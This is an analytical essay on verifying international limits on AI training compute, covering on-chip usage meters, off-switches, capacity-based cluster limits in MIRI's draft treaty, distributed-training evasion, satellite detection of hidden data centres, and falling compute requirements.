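Even a perfect count of operations does not show what the work was for. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Running a finished model of the same size on 45 trillion tokens for its users takes 2 × 100 billion × 45 trillion, which is also 9 × 10²⁴.

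Counts of data moved would distinguish training from text generation for a few users, because that kind of generation needs far more memory traffic per useful operation. But the totals could be much the same for a chip reading long prompts as for one that was training.

Telling permitted from forbidden training is even harder. The same program could train a model on medical textbooks or on instructions for cyberattacks, and the operation counts might be identical.

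A meter could help if it kept a separate total for each declared job. Before a job started, the prover would register a fingerprint of the job's program and data, and the chip would record operations under that fingerprint until the job ended. Any difference between the chip's overall total and the sum of the job totals would be undeclared work. A prover could still run a forbidden job under a permitted job's fingerprint unless something checked that the fingerprint matched the program and data in use. That check could come from a more capable device beside the chip or from re-running a random sample of the recorded work.

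### Three designs

**Adapted performance counters** would need the least new hardware. According to a RAND report that Ansari cites, the H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power. A manufacturer could protect some of these and have the chip sign their values. Ansari considers this the cheapest of the three approaches but the weakest against a determined owner, because the counters are meant for debugging and firmware can access them. This approach suits domestic regulation, where most companies cooperate and a court can punish those that don't.

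Petrie's design, described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), uses **many small security blocks** spread across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as a piece of the addition circuitry, and holds a usage allowance:

- The allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
- A valid licence raises it by a set amount.
- Each operation lowers it by one.
- At zero, the block stops its part of the chip from working.

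Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, according to Ansari. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, because the chip's results would be wrong if even a few had stopped. But the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single enclosure to protect them all.

In Petrie's design, the verifier knows how many operations it has licensed, and the chip cannot do more. The chip may have done fewer, because any unused allowance disappears when the power goes off. The design therefore does not have to save a running total through a power cut, but it gives only an upper limit on how many operations the chip has done.

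FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a separate guarantee processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe an early version in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024). All instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, so it could do more than count usage. Ansari says it could record fingerprints of the training data, avoid double counting across chips and support a claim that certain work did not take place. Aarne and Petrie see FlexHEG's main advantages in international governance (*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025).

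One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor. For a chip that moves terabytes per second, the slowdown could determine whether anyone would accept the design.

Ansari recommends using adapted counters for domestic rules in the near term and developing the guarantee processor for international agreements. That seems sensible, and early meters would give both sides practice with definitions, reports and disputes before much depended on them.

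### Measuring a chip is different from stopping it

Proposals often combine a meter with a way to disable the chip, but an agreement can include only the meter. O'Gara and colleagues divide a licensing system into a licence, a meter and a throttling action, which slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. RAND's version, called offline licensing, would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its performance. FlexHEG could meter use with or without disabling the chip, while Petrie's blocks are designed to do both.

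Monitoring a GPU doesn't require controlling it. Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence product, for example, collects data but cannot change how a GPU is configured or operates.

A mistake also does much more harm when the device can stop a chip. A failed meter gives the verifier one bad number, and the verifier can send an inspector, but a failed off-switch may interrupt thousands of chips working on the same job. If each chip wrongly stopped once in ten years, a cluster of 16,000 would have about 4.4 extra interruptions a day. Meta's Llama 3 training run, on up to that many chips, averaged 7.8 a day from all unexpected causes.

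The power to disable chips is also a political problem. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to depend on a foreign authority that could disable their computers. FlexHEG's designers propose that a licence should need approval from all or most of a group of governments, but nobody has worked out in detail how that would operate. An agreement that needs only an accurate record can avoid this problem by leaving out the off-switch, but its members would then have to respond to violations after they happen.

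### How close is a working meter?

In April 2026, Ansari classed on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would reach data centres after another 4 years. If development began at the end of 2026, meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

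Many components of an on-chip usage meter are further along than the complete device. The measurement method already works. Nvidia has used Pedersen and colleagues' method across large fleets, including 30 days of training on 6,144 chips. For security, FlexHEG's designers recommend open-source circuits such as OpenTitan. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to Support CHERI and PQC* reports that an earlier OpenTitan chip is already in mass production. Nobody has yet combined the measurement and security components inside a large AI chip and shown that they resist a skilled attacker. FlexHEG's designers expect that strong physical security could take several years.

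Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent for metering chips. Customers buy licences that unlock extra functions on processors they already own, and Intel's Linux driver can read a certificate recording how much they use those functions. This shows a chip maker can sell metered hardware without driving its customers away. But a state might spend heavily to defeat a meter that limited its AI programme, while a customer who cheated Intel would only save some money.

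The four-year estimate for adoption could be too long or too short. If total capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips made before the change would supply only 16% of it after two years and under 3% after four. If an agreement froze chip production, adoption would take longer, because the unmetered chips would remain in use until they wore out. This is a reason to put meters into chips before an agreement exists, even if nobody switches them on.

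### Objections to metering

Critics worry that monitoring will turn into surveillance. O'Gara and colleagues take this seriously and add that even the fear of leaks could make developers race harder. A meter that reports a few monthly totals reveals far less than a log of programs or data, but a rival might still infer from a sudden rise in a laboratory's total that a large training run had begun. Reporting the totals later, or only as a national sum, would reduce that risk but also delay the discovery of a violation.

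The chip industry's main objection is about security. Nvidia's *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* argues that kill switches and backdoors create single points of failure. It compares built-in controls to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it was never widely used.

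The argument is strong against an off-switch but weaker against a meter, which doesn't need to read a customer's data or accept commands that change how the chip works. A meter does add circuits and signing keys that someone could attack, and a badly designed one could leak information. Publishing the design would let outsiders look for flaws before criminals or spies found them.

A rival state has a different worry, because the manufacturer could have built a false counter. China would have to trust meters in Nvidia's chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Open designs help only if the factory follows them. Inspectors could check by taking apart a random sample of chips. As with recorded traffic, a sample of about 300 would usually be enough to catch tampering with 1% of all the chips, if examination could reveal it. Ansari argues that an agreement should aim to make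 tampering evident rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors do.

The extra circuits would probably be a minor part of the cost. O'Gara and colleagues expect more trouble from sealed enclosures, which must let out hundreds of watts of heat and may prevent technicians from repairing the hardware inside. Adapted counters largely avoid these problems but give weaker protection.

A meter built into new chips would not cover chips already installed. Some current models might get a weaker meter through new firmware, since they already have the counters, but their owners would have more ways to interfere with it. For the rest, the verifier would need to use outside sensors or count each chip as if it ran at peak speed all month. Under a cap on total use, the second option would give owners a reason to retire old chips, since even an idle one would count toward the cap at full capacity.

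## Which limits can be checked from capacity alone, and which need a record of use?

A verifier can check some limits without a usage meter. A party with only 16 H100s cannot do more arithmetic in a year than 16 H100s running at full speed. If that ceiling is below the limit, counting the chips is enough to show compliance. At a large data centre, the ceiling is so far above most limits that a chip count can rarely show whether the operator complied.

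### Limits on rates, totals and capabilities

Arms-control treaties have limited both what states own and what they do. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the displacement of warships, a fixed property that the parties could list in an inventory. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, so every new test needed its own measurement. The full version of MIRI's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), cites both as precedents.

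The draft combines the two kinds of limit. Any cluster above 16 H100e would have to be in a monitored facility. Training above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP would cover further training of models that predate the agreement. Developers have already released many of those models, so nobody can recall them, but a state can still try to stop large modifications.

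Governments have also used both kinds of limit. According to Ansari, the 2023 US executive order on AI required cloud providers to report clusters exceeding both 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 Gbit/s of network bandwidth. Reaching that speed at 16-bit precision takes about 101,000 H100s. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a total number of operations, and Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States set up an independent way to check the figures companies report.

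Two US bills take other approaches. One would ban superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on 23 September 2026 (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Their published summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems by what they can do, such as matching human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and names no quantity of compute. A regulator would have to test models to enforce that definition, and people may disagree about the results. A critic argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

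The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders had earlier introduced in the U.S. Senate, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. Such a rule is easy to check because construction is visible in satellite images. But a ban on construction alone would not freeze capacity. Based on Epoch AI's power figures, an owner who replaced H100s with newer GB200s in an existing building could raise the building's capacity by about 75% without using more electricity.

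| Limit | What it names | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, clusters | 16 H100e | Capacity | Proposal |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast links | Capacity | Revoked |
| Data centre moratorium | New construction | Growth in capacity | Bill |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Total | Law |
| MIRI draft, training | 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP | Total | Proposal |
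| Superintelligence ban | Abilities of the system | Capability | Bill |

### How quickly chips reach a threshold

To find out whether a capacity limit can stand in for a limit on operations, the verifier turns the formula for operations around:

time = threshold / (chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization)

Sixteen H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of 16 × 990 × 10¹² = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

| Threshold | 16-bit, full speed | 16-bit, 40% of peak | 8-bit, full speed |
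|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days | 18 days | 3.7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days | 6 months | 37 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 5 years | 1 year |

Scher and colleagues also get 7.3 days and 2 years, but they assume 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, which happens to equal the full 16-bit speed.

Training in 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic shortens a run but doesn't change which models are legal, because the draft treaty counts an operation the same in either format. A model that needs 10²⁴ operations therefore reaches the limit in both. If the treaty counted an 8-bit operation as half, a developer could do twice as much training within the limit by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit.

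A verifier who relies on capacity alone has to assume the chips run in their fastest number format. Four Blackwell Ultras have a combined TPP of 240,000, just under the draft's cluster limit of 253,440. At their peak 4-bit speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over six months. Few developers would train a model entirely in 4-bit arithmetic, but the verifier can't rule it out from chip counts.

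The cluster limit therefore helps enforce the draft's three thresholds to different degrees. It makes a 10²⁴ run slow enough that most violators would look for another way. It does not prevent a 10²² run, which Scher and colleagues accept because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. The 10²³ limit on modifying older models falls in between. Someone with 16 H100s could exceed it in about six months at ordinary efficiency, without owning a cluster that required monitoring.

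Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 partly because few individuals own that many H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and partly because smaller clusters are harder to find. A note to *Article II*, the online version of the definitions, says this is twice the limit that the accompanying book described as clearly safe. Lowering the limit to 8 would double every time in the table.

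A site with 100,000 H100s running at their 16-bit peak would reach 10²² FLOP in under two minutes, 10²⁴ in under three hours and the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in 28 hours. In 30 days it could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To rule out a 10²⁴ FLOP run in that month without knowing what the chips did, the verifier would have to show that they averaged less than 0.4% of their peak speed.

Suppose instead that the site runs lawful work at 40% of peak. It then performs about 10²⁶ operations a month, so an illegal run of 10²⁴ operations would be 1% of the total. Compute accounting is far too imprecise to detect a 1% difference. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips, genuine uncertainty about efficiency left 30% of the chip-hours in doubt. A verifier at a site this large therefore needs evidence about individual jobs as well as the total.

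Some proposals set a speed limit low enough to largely enforce a limit on total operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and also cap computing speed. Miotti and colleagues set the cap at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, at which a cluster would need more than three years to reach the banned total. Aguirre sets it at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, at which a cluster would need 116 days. Inspectors who counted chips once a year could therefore rely on the first cap to prevent a banned run, but not the second.

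### The case for counting chips, and two ways around it

Counting chips requires no estimate of efficiency, no access to anyone's code and no agreement about whether to include recomputation. A limit on the number of chips also restricts what a party could do after deciding to cheat. A record of operations covers only past use, and a country with 100,000 idle H100s could complete a 10²⁴-operation run in seven hours at 40% of peak. This is one reason the draft would let its governing council, initially the United States and China, cap how many AI chips the world makes each year.

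However, a limit on the size of each cluster doesn't limit how many clusters someone has. In distributed training, many small sites each train on a different part of the data and periodically combine their adjustments to the model. The draft forbids this by treating chips networked for a joint job as one cluster. It also counts separate machines as one cluster if the links between them exceed 25 Gbit/s, which is faster than almost any connection outside a data centre.

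Slow links hamper distributed training. The adjustments for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, come to 200 GB. Sending them once takes about a minute at 25 Gbit/s and nearly half an hour at 1 Gbit/s. An evader can send less by compressing the data or exchanging it less often, but this usually makes the model somewhat worse.

MIRI conceded in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) that the draft had dealt with this threat inadequately. An evader could hide thousands of GPUs at small sites and, if inspectors found one site, deny that it was part of anything larger. MIRI therefore added a second limit to the definition of a cluster, set at 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s.

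The effect depends on the chip. The old definition allowed about 107 H20s in an unmonitored cluster, because the H20 has so little arithmetic capacity for its memory. The new one allows 13. The number of H200s falls from 16 to 9, while the number of H100s stays at 16. According to MIRI's simulations, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. (MIRI's *Summary*, published in May, still describes the cluster limit as 16 H100e and leaves out the memory limit.)

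MIRI thinks such an operation would probably come to light, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites and some of them would talk. This argument is convincing for a frontier-scale run, but not for one just above the draft's own limit. If one cluster of 16 H100s takes five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% of peak, five clusters, with 80 chips worth about $2.5 million, take one year. Even if slow links between sites cut efficiency to a third, 15 sites with one cluster each could finish in a year, and a handful of loyal technicians could run them.

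No national chip count is accurate to within 80 chips, so the 10²⁴ limit is not really enforceable against a patient evader. The draft can tolerate some violations of this size because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, took about three times the 10²⁴ limit to train. Reaching 10²⁶ in a year would take 500 clusters and about $250 million even with no loss of efficiency, and MIRI's argument about witnesses is much stronger at that scale.

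Chips that nobody has declared are the other way around a count. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three sub-problems:

- Preventing escape means making sure that monitored chips do no forbidden work.
- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means making sure that every newly made chip enters a monitored facility.
- Detecting hidden capacity means finding existing chips that were never declared.

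They expect the third to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. The next table shows what makes a hidden site visible, by their account, and how long the site would need to reach three thresholds at 40% of its 16-bit peak.

| Hidden site | What might reveal it | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | A 10 MW load and cooling plant too large for the building | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
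| 1,000 H100s | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100 H100s | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably identify sites above about 10 MW. A site just below that size could exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days and a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Satellite detection can therefore help enforce a 10²⁷ limit, but does little to enforce the draft's limit, which is a thousand times lower. The cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s that Miotti and colleagues propose equals about 10,000 H100s, which is almost exactly the size below which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

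The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes from one image classifier, which found every facility above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that a state deliberately concealing a site might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, which neither a chip count nor a record of use would cover.

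### Large sites with lawful work to do

The strongest reason to record use is that capacity limits low enough to make records unnecessary would shut down most of the AI industry. To rule out a 10²⁴ FLOP training run within a year, a verifier could allow each party only 32 H100s, or 16 if the chips might use 8-bit arithmetic. Companies have millions, and much of their use would remain legal. Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using existing models, so their monitoring first separates inference on those models from the training of new ones.

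This task becomes more important as inference grows. At OpenAI, inference reached about half of all compute in 2025. If its share also grows at other companies, installed capacity will become a worse guide to how much training they do. Recording use will also become harder, because if a company doubles a site's capacity to serve more users, an illegal run of 10²⁴ operations falls from 1% of the month's total to 0.5%.

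One response is to make large-scale training physically difficult. The draft would let its technical body restrict the bandwidth between chips, so that a site could answer users' requests but not coordinate thousands of chips on one job. Inspectors can check cables and switches more easily than they can interpret power readings. But progress in distributed training would weaken this restriction by reducing the need for fast links. MIRI's summary lists decentralized training among the kinds of research the agreement would restrict.

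Separating inference from training also assumes that only training is dangerous. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters, which leaves out better prompting or letting a finished model work longer on a problem. A company could run 10²⁶ operations that way without using any of its training allowance. Scher and colleagues see models that reason at length before answering as an early sign that capability may come to depend less on large training runs. They argue that an agreement should come before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run, because a later agreement would need much more invasive controls on inference.

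Where inspectors cannot establish what chips are doing, the draft's rule is to switch them off and keep checking that they stay off. Verifying that chips are off is much easier than verifying how much they are used, because the verifier needs no utilization figure, number format or explanation for recomputation. Gathering the chips in a few places helps, since one switch can cut the power to a whole facility.

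The draft gives states 120 days to move every cluster above the limit into declared facilities. They would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, so a state could not remove a chip from the count by declaring it broken and then repair it later.

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this fallback when they conclude that preventing escape stays feasible as thresholds fall, since each chip is individually supervised. Their conclusion is doubtful without the fallback, because at a site of 100,000 H100s, lowering the threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP shrinks the run that inspectors must notice from 1% to 0.01% of a month's operations. Only switching the chips off makes the problem independent of the threshold.

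Switched-off chips also need constant supervision. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any facility from an international airport within 12 hours. If the owner of 100,000 H100s switched them back on as soon as an inspection team left, the chips could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in seven hours, before another team arrived. Scher and colleagues therefore call for continuous on-site verification, using methods such as resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras.

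The main drawback is that applying the rule strictly would probably close many honest sites that only serve users, because inspectors using present methods would struggle to rule out a run that made up 1% of a busy site's work. Governments would be under heavy pressure to accept weaker evidence. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would ease that pressure considerably, because one illegal run would take up the site's entire output for a month.

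### When training needs fewer operations

Sceptics of compute limits argue that a fixed number loses its meaning as methods improve. Scher and colleagues take this objection seriously and cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations a year after they published the draft could match what took 3 × 10²⁴ at the time, roughly the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. After a little over four years, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had taken 10²⁶.

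To keep the same level of capability out of reach, the agreement would have to lower its cluster limit at the same pace:

| Years after the start | Limit if needs fall 3-fold a year | Limit if needs fall 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 H100e | 16 H100e |
| 1 | 5.3 H100e | 2.7 H100e |
| 2 | 1.8 H100e | 0.44 H100e |
| 3 | 0.59 H100e | 0.07 H100e |

The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 paper, and progress may have been faster since, so the table also includes a sixfold rate. According to MIRI's summary, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs. The limit would therefore reach ordinary home computers after about three and a half to four and a half years at the slower rate, or two to three years at the faster one. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

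Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own, according to the same 2024 paper. An agreement's members would have years of warning of a steady decline, but they might have no warning of a jump like that.

For these reasons, the draft restricts research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues say research bans are normally a bad idea but consider this one unavoidable. If the ban worked, the limits in the table would fall much more slowly. Nobody knows how well it would work, because a few people with a modest number of chips can do useful research on algorithms. A better algorithm is also far easier to hide than a data centre.

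By contrast, Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed limit applies to more models each year. The recommendation doesn't fully conflict with the case for lower limits, because the two serve different goals. A regulator that wants to concentrate on the few largest developers has reason to raise the limit as they grow, while an agreement meant to keep a certain capability out of everyone's reach has to lower it.

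The draft agreement allows its thresholds to be changed at short notice. The head of its technical body could change them immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. A lower threshold helps only if inspectors can find the smaller sites that could break it. If the compute needed for training falls threefold each year, it falls tenfold in about two years. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could then train what had previously taken 10,000, with a tenth of the power draw and much less visible cooling.

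A limit on capabilities, like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, would not become outdated in this way. Scher and colleagues would prefer one in principle, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. By the time a test shows that a model is too capable, the developer already has it. The draft therefore uses compute to decide which training runs need permission, and capability tests to revise the thresholds. Inspectors would examine models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the technical body could lower the limits if those models were more capable than expected.
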